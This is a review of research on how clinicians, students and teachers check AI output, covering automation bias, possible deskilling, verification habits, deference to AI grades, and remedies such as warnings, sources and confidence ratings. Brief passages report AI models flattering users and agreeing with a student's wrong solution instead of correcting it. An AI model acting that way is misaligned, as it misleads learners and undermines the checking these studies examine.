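Experts resist wrong advice better than novices, at least when reading medical images. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people read brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features as aneurysms (dangerous bulges in an artery).

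| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans with a false AI finding rated normal: AI hidden | Scans with a false AI finding rated normal: AI shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

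When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of mammogram readers were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong. A hospital that saw only the results with correct suggestions might wrongly conclude that a novice with AI is as good as an expert.

The mammogram figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap exists because right suggestions helped readers. The brain scan study isolates the harm better because it compares the same scans with and without AI, but it is very small. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern for language models, in which more training protected radiology residents from wrong estimates, but only 20 residents took part.

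Experience protects clinicians less from wrong AI advice when the task doesn't draw on that experience. Most of the dermatologists in Chanda's study were well past their training, but they still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI.

### Do doctors lose the skill they need to check?

If experts catch more errors, regular use of AI could do lasting harm by weakening their skills. The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. To notice a growth the AI misses, the doctor has to be able to find it unaided.

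Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced it. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that this rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

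The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI, and said the heavier workload might explain the fall. The researchers were surprised that detection fell more in centres that started with higher rates. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good period tends to do worse in the next one.

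A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
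|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse without AI than before, but the trial is too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

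Training with AI from the start may even help doctors. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who learned endoscopy with AI did better on quality measures afterwards, though the researchers compared only six people.

Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but the evidence for it is still weak. None of these studies measured how often doctors caught the AI's errors, and spotting a polyp on a moving image is a different skill from noticing that a well-written reply has left out a diagnosis. Researchers could test whether the second skill fades by giving doctors the same kind of faulty drafts before and after a year of using AI for their messages.

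## How do students check AI answers?

Students often haven't yet learned enough to check an AI's answers, whereas experienced doctors may lose knowledge they once had. An error can also harm the student's own learning. A wrong explanation can leave them believing something false long after they hand in the homework, while a wrong figure in a consultant's report misleads the client.

### What do students say about checking?

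In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed 313 university students in China, and 91.6% endorsed verifying AI output. While 89.1% said they had become more efficient with AI, only 74.4% said they had improved at judging whether its output is accurate. A student who was already a good judge could reasonably disagree that they had improved, but some students do doubt their ability. One told the interviewers that "my judgment is not yet that strong", though this student still looked up data and citations in authoritative sources.

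Students appear to check AI output less when a survey asks how often they do it. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) describes a King's College London poll of 1,000 university students, in which 15% always check AI output, 28% usually do, and 19% rarely or never do. Yet 85% of those who use AI had found problems with its work. The two surveys covered different students, but differences in their questions probably explain much of the gap between the other survey's 91.6% and the 43% here who always or usually check, as they do in polls of office workers.

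School pupils seem to check less than university students. *Neue Studie* (Kaiser-Müller, 2026) reports a survey in which 40% of young people rarely or never check whether a chatbot's answers are right, and 52% rely on them to be correct. IfaK (2026), a German institute that studies children's media, surveyed about 60 young people and found that 88% had come across false AI answers but only 37% checked systematically. That sample is too small to support strong conclusions about pupils in general.

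Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), the best recent survey of pupils, covers 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17. Seven in ten use AI for schoolwork. Of these, 35% sometimes get an answer from AI and fix or improve it based on what they know, 31% rewrite an answer to sound like them, and 25% use one as it is. Pupils could choose more than one option. Only the first clearly involves checking, because a pupil can put a wrong answer into their own words without noticing the error.

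Few pupils get much help with checking AI answers. In the same survey, 44% said a teacher had discussed when to use AI, but only 26% said one had discussed how to tell whether its information is accurate. In the UK, Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* (2026) reports that 15% of almost 4,000 pupils felt they had received enough guidance. More than half of the pupils in the publisher's previous survey struggled to tell whether AI information was accurate, according to EdExec's *Most Pupils Use AI but Doubt Truth, Study Finds*.

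### Why is asking the same AI again a weak check?

Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 computer engineering students in Abu Dhabi how they identify hallucinations (*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, 2026). Of the 96 usable comments, 46% described some way of verifying answers. The others described impressions, which miss errors that look normal. For example, students were suspicious of answers that seemed illogical, too general or too long, and one gave "using big words to make it seem intelligent" as a warning sign.

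About 70% of the comments on verification described checking answers outside the AI, such as against lecture slides or a textbook, or by running the code. The other 30%, or roughly 13 comments, described going back to the same model. Students asked the question again, or asked the AI to elaborate, name a source or say how confident it was.

One student reasoned that if the answer changes each time, the model is probably guessing. That is sensible, because two conflicting answers can't both be right, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 basic mechanics questions, 100 times each. It chose the same answer every time on 13 of the questions, and two of those answers were wrong. A student who asked either of those two questions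 again would have become more confident in a mistake. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but repeating a question still can't reveal the ones a model makes consistently.

Challenging the AI has a different weakness, because it may change its answer to agree with the student rather than to correct an error. A student in Abu Dhabi noticed that the model sometimes adopted a wrong solution they had supplied, and said this was because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong".

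Asking for a source is useful only if the student opens it. One of Fan and Liu's interviewees learned this after receiving invented references, and now asks for a link to each paper and checks that the paper exists. Another checked answers by seeing whether different AI systems agreed. This is better than asking one system twice, because a second model may not repeat the first one's mistake, but models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes.

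### What do students do when the AI is wrong?

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied 315 conversations between 182 university students and ChatGPT during short science, maths and economics quizzes. Students followed ChatGPT's advice in 131 of the 212 conversations where it was right and relevant (62%), and in 30 of the 56 where it was wrong (54%). This difference could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign that students could tell good advice from bad.

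Zheng and colleagues concluded that the students did not rely on AI too much, partly because students ignored good advice and got the question wrong 46 times, but followed wrong advice and got it wrong only 13 times. However, ChatGPT was right far more often than it was wrong, so students had more chances to make the first mistake. When they had the chance to make each mistake, they did so at almost the same rate (22% and 23%).

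The numbers are also rough. An AI model judged whether ChatGPT's advice was right and whether the student had followed it, and the model agreed with human judges a little over 85% of the time. Of the 30 students who followed advice the model judged wrong, 17 still got the question right, so some of that advice may have been sound or only partly wrong. The quizzes took place in autumn 2023, when many students were new to chatbots.

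Half of the students who followed correct, relevant advice still got the question wrong. In one example, ChatGPT gave the right formula for entropy, which divides heat by temperature. The student divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvins. Checking the formula would not have caught this, because the error was in how the student used it.

### Do students check more as they gain experience?

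In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) followed a Boston University course from January to May 2026. At the start and end of the semester, they asked students to describe what, if anything, they did to check an AI's answers:

| How students said they check | Start (100 students) | End (99 students) |
|---|---|---|
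| Solve the problem again themselves | 25 | 30 |
| Trace the AI's steps | 34 | 26 |
| Compare with course materials | 13 | 16 |
| Compare with online sources | 8 | 14 |
| Check very little, or only in some cases | 5 | 12 |

By the end, more students described the stronger checks, but more also described hardly checking at all. Part of the increase in students who hardly check may come from new users, since students who don't use AI have no checking habits to report, and the share who had never used it for mechanics fell from 33% to 6%. AI models sorted the answers into categories, and nobody has yet compared the results with a human's sorting. Most of the students were in a class whose instructor gave short demonstrations of AI, so their habits may not be typical.

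Solving the problem themselves is a strong check because it gives students an independent answer to compare with the AI's. Redoing a task at work wastes the time AI was supposed to save, but it gives students the practice their homework was meant to provide. Following the AI's steps is a quicker but weaker check, since each step can look reasonable to a student who doesn't know which assumption the problem requires.

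### How many planted errors do learners report?

Li, Song and colleagues (2025) measured this most clearly in an experiment reported in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make factual errors about the topic each person was studying. The 177 participants, who included college students and older adults, also had an online textbook and access to search engines. They could report problems using a button on every chatbot answer, and could earn a small bonus for doing so.

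Learners had, on average, only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university, Stevens Institute of Technology. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25–30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the true catch rate could be above 15%. But practice scores fell by more than half, so most learners can't have noticed the errors and just not reported them. An ordinary chatbot would probably cause a smaller drop, because the researchers aimed the errors at the material people were about to practise. The two groups may also have differed in other ways because the study was quasi-experimental, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

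Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. Others assumed the chatbot was more reliable than they were, particularly when they were new to the topic. Learners who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell more among women and people who knew less about statistics. Non-native speakers might have been less likely to report errors because reading critically in a second language takes more effort, but it is unclear why scores fell more among women.

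### Do students who know more catch more errors?

Checking an AI answer against one's own knowledge works well for experts but badly for beginners. Suppose a chatbot says that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the result is a fluke, which is a common misreading. A statistician would object immediately. A student who has never heard of p-values has nothing to compare the claim with, and one who already believes it will take the answer as confirmation. Both students need to check more than the statistician does, but neither has any reason to suspect an error. They would also notice fewer errors if they did check, so they have less reason to do it.

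A randomised trial supports a link between knowledge and catching errors. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) had 252 learners solve 12 maths problems. Three groups got AI feedback that contained errors none, half or all of the time, and a fourth group got no feedback. Learners who scored higher on a test beforehand were better at recognising faulty feedback.

Prior knowledge made no clear difference to how much people learned. Learners who got only faulty feedback improved more than those who got none. They also spent longer on the problems and felt more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed something was wrong and so thought harder. This is plausible, but it would work only for errors that people can notice.

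*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, also distinguishes errors that are easy to spot from convincing ones. In some of the obvious errors, the AI did not accept 30 cents as equal to 0.30 euros, and mentioned birds and fish in feedback about a table of dog and cat owners. The convincing errors were wrong explanations of statistical concepts. Students can dismiss the obvious errors, and might even learn something by working out what the feedback should have been. The wrong explanations are likely to do more harm, because students who need the feedback are unlikely to recognise them.

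Students who have studied a subject can do much better. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to problems in mechanics or electromagnetism. Two of the solutions were wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a course in at least one of these subjects. They accepted only 7.9% of the wrong solutions, but they also rejected 21.1% of the correct ones, so some of their success came from general suspicion.

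Knowledge is only one possible reason for the gap between 92% and 15%. The engineering students had to decide whether each solution was right, whereas Li's learners were trying to learn statistics and could accept an answer and move on. Being told to look for errors probably helps a lot, but students in an ordinary study session don't get that instruction before each answer.

The engineering students who used AI more tended to be worse at judging the solutions (a correlation of −0.36). Students who struggle with a subject may turn to AI more, so this doesn't show that using AI weakened their judgment. In the Boston course, 10 of the 24 students with the best midterm results had never used AI for mechanics when the semester started, compared with 3 of the 22 with the worst.

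### Which checks need less expertise?

Some checks let a beginner find an error without already knowing the right answer:

- **Opening a source** shows whether it exists, and often whether it contains the quotation or figure the AI gave.
- **Running code** shows whether it works at all. One student in Abu Dhabi had code for a small circuit board that looked correct but failed when tested.
- **Putting an answer back into the problem** can test a solution that the student couldn't have found. If an AI says that *x* = 2 solves *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0, the student only has to work out that 4 − 10 + 6 is zero.

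Each of these checks catches only some kinds of error. For example, a correct solution to an equation is no use if the AI set up the wrong equation. One of Fan and Liu's interviewees accepted an inaccurate answer about tax law, an unfamiliar subject, and concluded that you need to understand a field to judge AI output about it. Explanations of concepts are especially hard to test because there is nothing to run or calculate. A student can compare them with a textbook, but has to understand both well enough to see where they differ.

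Students also have to use the checks available to them. Li's learners had a textbook and a search engine but still missed most of the errors. In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), shorter answers helped people spot logical errors but did not make them consult other sources more. Beginners are therefore safer deciding in advance which claims to look up than waiting until something seems wrong.

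Trying the problem before asking the AI also gives a student an answer to compare with the AI's. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, and the student knows where to look for a mistake even if they can't yet tell which answer contains it. In the US survey of teenagers, 43% of those who use AI for schoolwork said they ask it to check an answer after finishing an assignment. At the start of the semester in the Boston course, 45 of 100 students described trying problems themselves first, and at the end 36 of 99 did.

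## How do teachers and tutors check AI drafts, marks and feedback?

Teachers usually know their subject well enough to spot mistakes that their pupils would miss. They can also judge whether a correct message suits the pupil who will read it, and much of the checking in the best trial so far involved this judgement.

### What happens when a tutor approves every message?

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, an online maths platform, reports a randomised trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. It ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025. Pupils worked through short sets of multiple-choice questions. When a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question in a set wrong, the trial followed these steps:

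1. The platform alerted a team of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, and one of them opened a chat with the pupil.
2. The platform chose at random whether the tutor would write the messages or supervise LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching.
3. In supervised chats, LearnLM received the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. It then drafted a short message, usually a question to help the pupil find the mistake.
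4. The tutor approved, edited or replaced the draft. The rule was to revise it until they would be happy to send it as their own.
5. After the chat, the pupil tried the same question again.

Pupils in a second group got a prewritten hint instead of a chat. Those in the tutoring group knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not a tutor used it, so pupils had no special reason to doubt a particular message.

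Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The figure rises to 76.4% with edits of one or two characters, which nearly always removed or changed an emoji. The pupils did well:

| Pupils who answered correctly | Prewritten hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the set | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
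| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM clearly beat the hints. On the next topic, it also did 5.5 points better than tutors working alone, but that lead is less certain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Pupils reached that topic on the same day, so the trial didn't test whether the benefit lasted.

No pupils received LearnLM's drafts unchecked, so the trial supports the combination of AI and tutor but can't show how much the tutor's checking contributed.

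### What does a check add when errors are rare?

The team found five factual errors in the 3,617 drafts, or about one in 700. In one draft, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Another draft contained a stray word in Chinese characters. The other three got a detail of the exercise or the pupil's answer wrong, such as giving the answer as "Certain" when the pupil had chosen "Impossible". A tutor with the question on screen could spot all of these quickly.

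The tutors corrected all five errors, but their catch rate is unknown because the team reviewed only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. This review would have missed any error in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged, so five is the minimum number of errors.

Most of the tutors' edits changed the pace, clarity or tone of a message rather than correcting errors. About 44% changed the pace of the conversation, typically to let a pupil move on after finding the answer. LearnLM tended to ask for an explanation first, and one tutor said pupils "just got frustrated" and lost interest. Another 34% made a message clearer or fitted it better to the exercise. For example, a tutor replaced a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 means with "So how many students are in the class?" About 20% changed the tone. LearnLM had no information about earlier chats, so only the tutor could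 greet a pupil as someone they had already helped twice.

These edits probably made the chats more pleasant, but nobody tested whether they improved learning. Some may have reduced it, since asking a student to explain a correct answer can reveal a lucky guess. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up teaching ideas from the drafts. If they used those ideas when tutoring alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

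Checking every message also limits how much time AI can save. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors managed an average of 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM and 2.3 without it. But each chat took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so they completed only about 16% more per hour. The AI cost less than half a penny per chat, and nearly all of the remaining 86p paid for the tutor's time. To save much more, a school would have to let tutors read less carefully or send some messages unread. With errors this rare, that might be reasonable for maths questions with known answers. The team cautions that the results provide little evidence about subjects such as history or literature.

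### Do teachers correct wrong AI marks?

A mark is harder to check than a chat message. A teacher can't tell whether 58 out of 100 is fair without reading the work, and by then they have done much of the marking themselves.

Megalokonomou and colleagues tested whether teachers correct wrong marks in an experiment with over 1,300 teachers in Greece. PsyPost reports that the teachers graded pupils' work that came with a deliberately wrong score, which the researchers randomly attributed to an AI or a human colleague. The work was identical in both cases. *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, in The Educator, reports that when the score was too harsh, the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger if the score was attributed to AI.

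The 22% is a relative difference, so it doesn't show how many pupils would have ended up with an unfair grade. It also measures only the added effect of labelling a mark as AI-generated. A colleague's mark can anchor a teacher too, much as the asking price influenced estate agents, so measuring the full effect of seeing an AI mark requires a group of teachers who see no mark. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* is a registered trial that includes such a group, and its registry entry lists it as in development.

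EducationHQ's *Teachers more likely to trust AI than humans, even when it's wrong* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who called themselves confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The age difference fits the finding that experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better than novices. The result for teachers with postgraduate degrees is more surprising, and suggests that schools shouldn't assume their best-qualified staff will catch the AI's errors.

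Deferring to harsh AI marks matters because current models can mark very harshly. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared the marks of seven models with those of teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. All seven gave lower marks on average, by 6 to 48 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's marks correlated best with the assistants' (0.74) but were 41 points lower on average. Because it ranked the projects in roughly the same order as the assistants did, a teacher who checked only that better projects got higher marks might not notice that the marks were too low. Marking a few projects by hand first would reveal this.

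The comparison may exaggerate how harshly the models marked, because they didn't have the results of running the students' code and used a slightly different marking scheme. The assistants may also have marked generously.

Some other marking errors are harder to find:

- **Unexpected methods.** *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), a study of engineering coursework, sorted the grading discrepancies by cause. About 13% arose because a student had used a valid method that the marking questions didn't anticipate. Another 23% were simple oversights, such as a missed minus sign. In 7.5%, the AI was right and the researchers were wrong, even after they had met to agree on the marks.
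- **Grade boundaries.** The University of Cambridge describes a test of three AI models on 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. The models were least accurate around the boundaries that separate a First from an Upper Second, or a pass from a fail. Re-marking only the essays that an AI places near a boundary might not solve this, because the AI may have put a borderline essay well clear of it.
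- **Marks that are too high.** Pupils in the classrooms that *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes often questioned AI scores, especially when a low score came with positive comments, and teachers stepped in. Few pupils are likely to complain about a generous mark. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which marking wrong answers as right harmed learning, because students were less likely to suspect a mistake.

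AI may be more useful for comments than for marks. In *When LLMs Help* (2026), a case study of a university course on mathematical proofs, an AI and the teaching assistants disagreed substantially about grades, but the assistants could still use the AI's feedback on work with major errors. A teacher can keep the helpful parts of a comment and delete the rest, which isn't possible with a mark.

### Which wrong feedback would only a teacher catch?

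*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, the study that distinguished obvious errors in statistics feedback from convincing ones, also recorded how often and where errors occurred. In January 2024, 70 students in Munich took a mock exam and received feedback from GPT-4 on up to 38 exercises each. GPT-4 had the correct solutions, but 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%) contained an error. Current models would probably make fewer errors.

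Teachers are needed to catch the convincing errors. In one exercise, a variable recorded only whether a household had any children, but in 30 cases GPT-4 treated it as the number of children and so explained the result incorrectly. In eight other cases, it confused ordered categories, such as school grades, with categories that have no order.

About 11% of the comments on wrong answers, where students most needed good feedback, contained an error, compared with under 3% of those on right answers. In a later survey, 93% of those who had taken the mock exam and answered the survey question rated the feedback as useful, so teachers can't treat student satisfaction as evidence that feedback is accurate.

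A teacher may not need to read every comment, because the errors were concentrated in certain exercises. Thirteen of the 38 exercises had none, while in one exercise GPT-4 made the same mistake 34 times by using the wrong table. A teacher who read five random comments on that exercise would have had about a 97% chance of seeing the mistake. Reading a few comments on each exercise is therefore much better than reading everything one student received, though it would still miss most one-off errors.

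The 7% figure depends on how carefully one researcher read the feedback. This researcher, who grades the real exam, read all of it, and a colleague checked only the flagged comments. As in the LearnLM trial, nobody counted what the first reader missed. However, the researchers also flagged comments that were merely confusing for beginners, which raises the figure.

### How much do teachers hand over to AI?

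Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations with Claude from accounts with university email addresses in May and June 2025. Developing courses and teaching materials accounted for 57% of them, and assessing students for 7%. Anthropic separated conversations in which the person worked with Claude on a task from those in which they handed the task to Claude.

For teaching, which includes making materials and practice problems, 77.4% of uses were collaborative. For grading, 48.9% of uses mostly handed the work to AI. Yet the 22 Northeastern University staff Anthropic surveyed considered grading the task AI was worst at. One had tried using a model to grade papers and found the results "simply not good enough".

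The 48.9% covers work that professors handed over in the conversation, but they may have checked the results afterwards. For example, a professor might paste in an essay, ask for a mark and then reread the essay to check it. A professor who spends ten messages refining a worksheet, on the other hand, may never check its answer key. Anthropic doesn't know how far the output influenced final grades. The category also includes keeping student records, which may be safer to delegate.

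Evidence from schools is thinner. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a pilot of an AI grading platform in which 13 of 19 teachers returned a survey. More than 60% could use the AI's marking schemes. Most made minor changes, none made major ones, and about a quarter hadn't tried the schemes. The Eedi tutors did something similar. Like other figures on editing, these don't show how carefully the teachers read the schemes.

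The evidence on the finished product is better for lesson planning. A 2024 trial by the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that tests teaching methods, found that AI reduced planning time by 31%, with no significant difference in the quality of the materials. Whatever checking these teachers did was apparently enough to keep quality up. The trial is weaker evidence on rare factual errors, which could slip into a few lessons without changing average quality. These studies give no comparable figure for marking, where the time saved depends heavily on how much of the work a teacher rereads.

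### What does official guidance tell teachers to check?

Teachers in England may use AI for planning, marking and feedback, but they must check that its output is accurate and appropriate. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2025) adds that final responsibility always rests with teachers and their school or college.

*The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), a set of training materials from the Department for Education, recommends that someone with subject expertise check AI resources before pupils use them and compare claims with trusted sources such as exam board specifications. Teachers should make sure that questions are hard enough, mark schemes are accurate and complete, and model answers would earn the marks. They should also look for bias, adapt the material to their class, and check and adapt any AI feedback on pupils' work.

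AI shouldn't predict attainment or make summative judgements, meaning final assessments of what a pupil has achieved. The BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says* reports that the government wants AI used only for "low-stakes" marking. A school teacher in England who let AI decide a final grade would be going against this guidance, though it doesn't bind the university staff in Anthropic's data.

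The Eedi tutors came close to what the Department asks for. They were qualified maths teachers who read each message before it went out and adapted many to the pupil. Ordinary teachers have less support. *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education*, a guide by the tutoring company Third Space Learning, says that half of teachers report having no AI policy at their school and most report no meaningful training.

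The Greek experiment points to a more basic problem with relying on professional judgement, because the AI's mark can influence the judgement meant to correct it. A teacher could follow the Department's advice in good faith, read the work with the AI's harsh mark beside it, and still leave the mark too low.

The British Council (2026) recommends two steps that rely less on a teacher's impression of the output. One is to test a tool on samples of work from a range of learners, which could reveal that it marks 40 points too harshly before it affects anyone. The other is to keep both the original AI feedback and the teacher's edited version, which could show a school what its teachers change.

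## What makes people check more, or catch more?

Designers and employers can change what people see beside an AI's answer, what they must do before accepting it, or who reviews the work. A good change makes people accept fewer wrong outputs while still accepting the right ones. Some changes only make people distrust all outputs, and others affect people's stated opinions of the AI without changing how they use it.

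### Do warnings work?

The simplest remedy is a written warning. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. This is a weak test of whether warnings help people catch errors, because both diagnoses were plausible and students rarely followed the advice even without the warning.

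Warnings seem to change attitudes more easily than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. Detailed labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but no label made them less open to its advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but not the influence of its specific false claims.

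A warning may work better if it tells people what to do. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from the US law school entrance test and estimate how many objects were in a photo. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some of the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed 44% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answer, while people who didn't see it followed 56%. The group that saw the reminder also followed slightly more of the right advice (71% compared with 66%).

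The reminder did not clearly help with the estimates. Each participant answered only two questions of each type, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the good result on logic could be luck. That result does fit Kelley and colleagues' finding that the public prefers concrete instructions to general warnings. But the experiment took only about ten minutes, and someone who sees the same reminder every day may stop noticing it.

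Another option is to tell people where the AI tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) in which short descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. These descriptions take more work than a general warning, because someone has to test the AI to write them, and again when the model changes.

### Should people see sources or explanations?

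Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a table of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the entries were wrong. One group checked the entries against the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an explanation by an AI.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
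|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong entries caught (implied) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right entries accepted (implied) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the two above them if exactly 30% of the entries in each group were wrong. People who read the explanations caught only about half as many errors as the others. They still did well overall because they accepted nearly everything and most of it was right. The groups' overall accuracy was so similar that the differences could be due to chance, so a company that measured only accuracy might choose the explanations because people who read them worked fastest.

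The paragraphs saved people more than a quarter of the time without reducing the catch rate, but people who saw them also rejected more correct entries. The paragraphs worked best for single facts. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, although their lead over the group with paragraphs could be due to chance. A summary can draw on parts of an article that the three paragraphs leave out.

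Explanations may not always be this harmful. Irons and colleagues told the AI to justify each entry, so it usually argued for the wrong ones too. An AI that argued both for and against each entry might mislead people less. The participants were also members of the public, who had little reason to care about the table. Still, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

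The cost-benefit account of checking predicts that a relevant passage will help people check an answer more than an explanation will, because the passage makes the answer easier to test, while the explanation mostly makes it more convincing. Showing the passage on the same screen also helps because few people click on links.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows food scientists the retrieved evidence before the AI's answer. Six researchers tried it and traced some errors to their origin. But they had no way of noticing when a fact was missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge.

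### Do confidence ratings help?

A confidence rating could save time by directing people to the answers that most need checking. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a drug. Many screenshots included a confidence rating, which the researchers set to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

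People rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and answers labeled low-confidence at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the meaningless labels affected ratings as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, and the experiment measured people's opinions of the answers, not whether they would have checked them.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One assumed that a very confident AI had already double-checked its work, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

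Bo and colleagues tested the effect of highlighting the AI's least certain words in red. On the logic questions, people followed 38% of wrong advice with the highlighting and 56% without it. They also followed less of the right advice, 52% instead of 66%. This second drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that the red text made people warier of all the advice. The highlighting showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, which differs from how likely a claim is to be true.

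Before displaying confidence ratings, a company should check that they match how often the AI is right. About nine in ten of the answers rated "90%" should be correct. If only seven in ten are, the ratings will encourage people to skip checks they should make.

### Is it better to answer first?

Making people give their own answer before they see the AI's gives them something to compare it with. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", obstacles meant to make people think before they accept advice.

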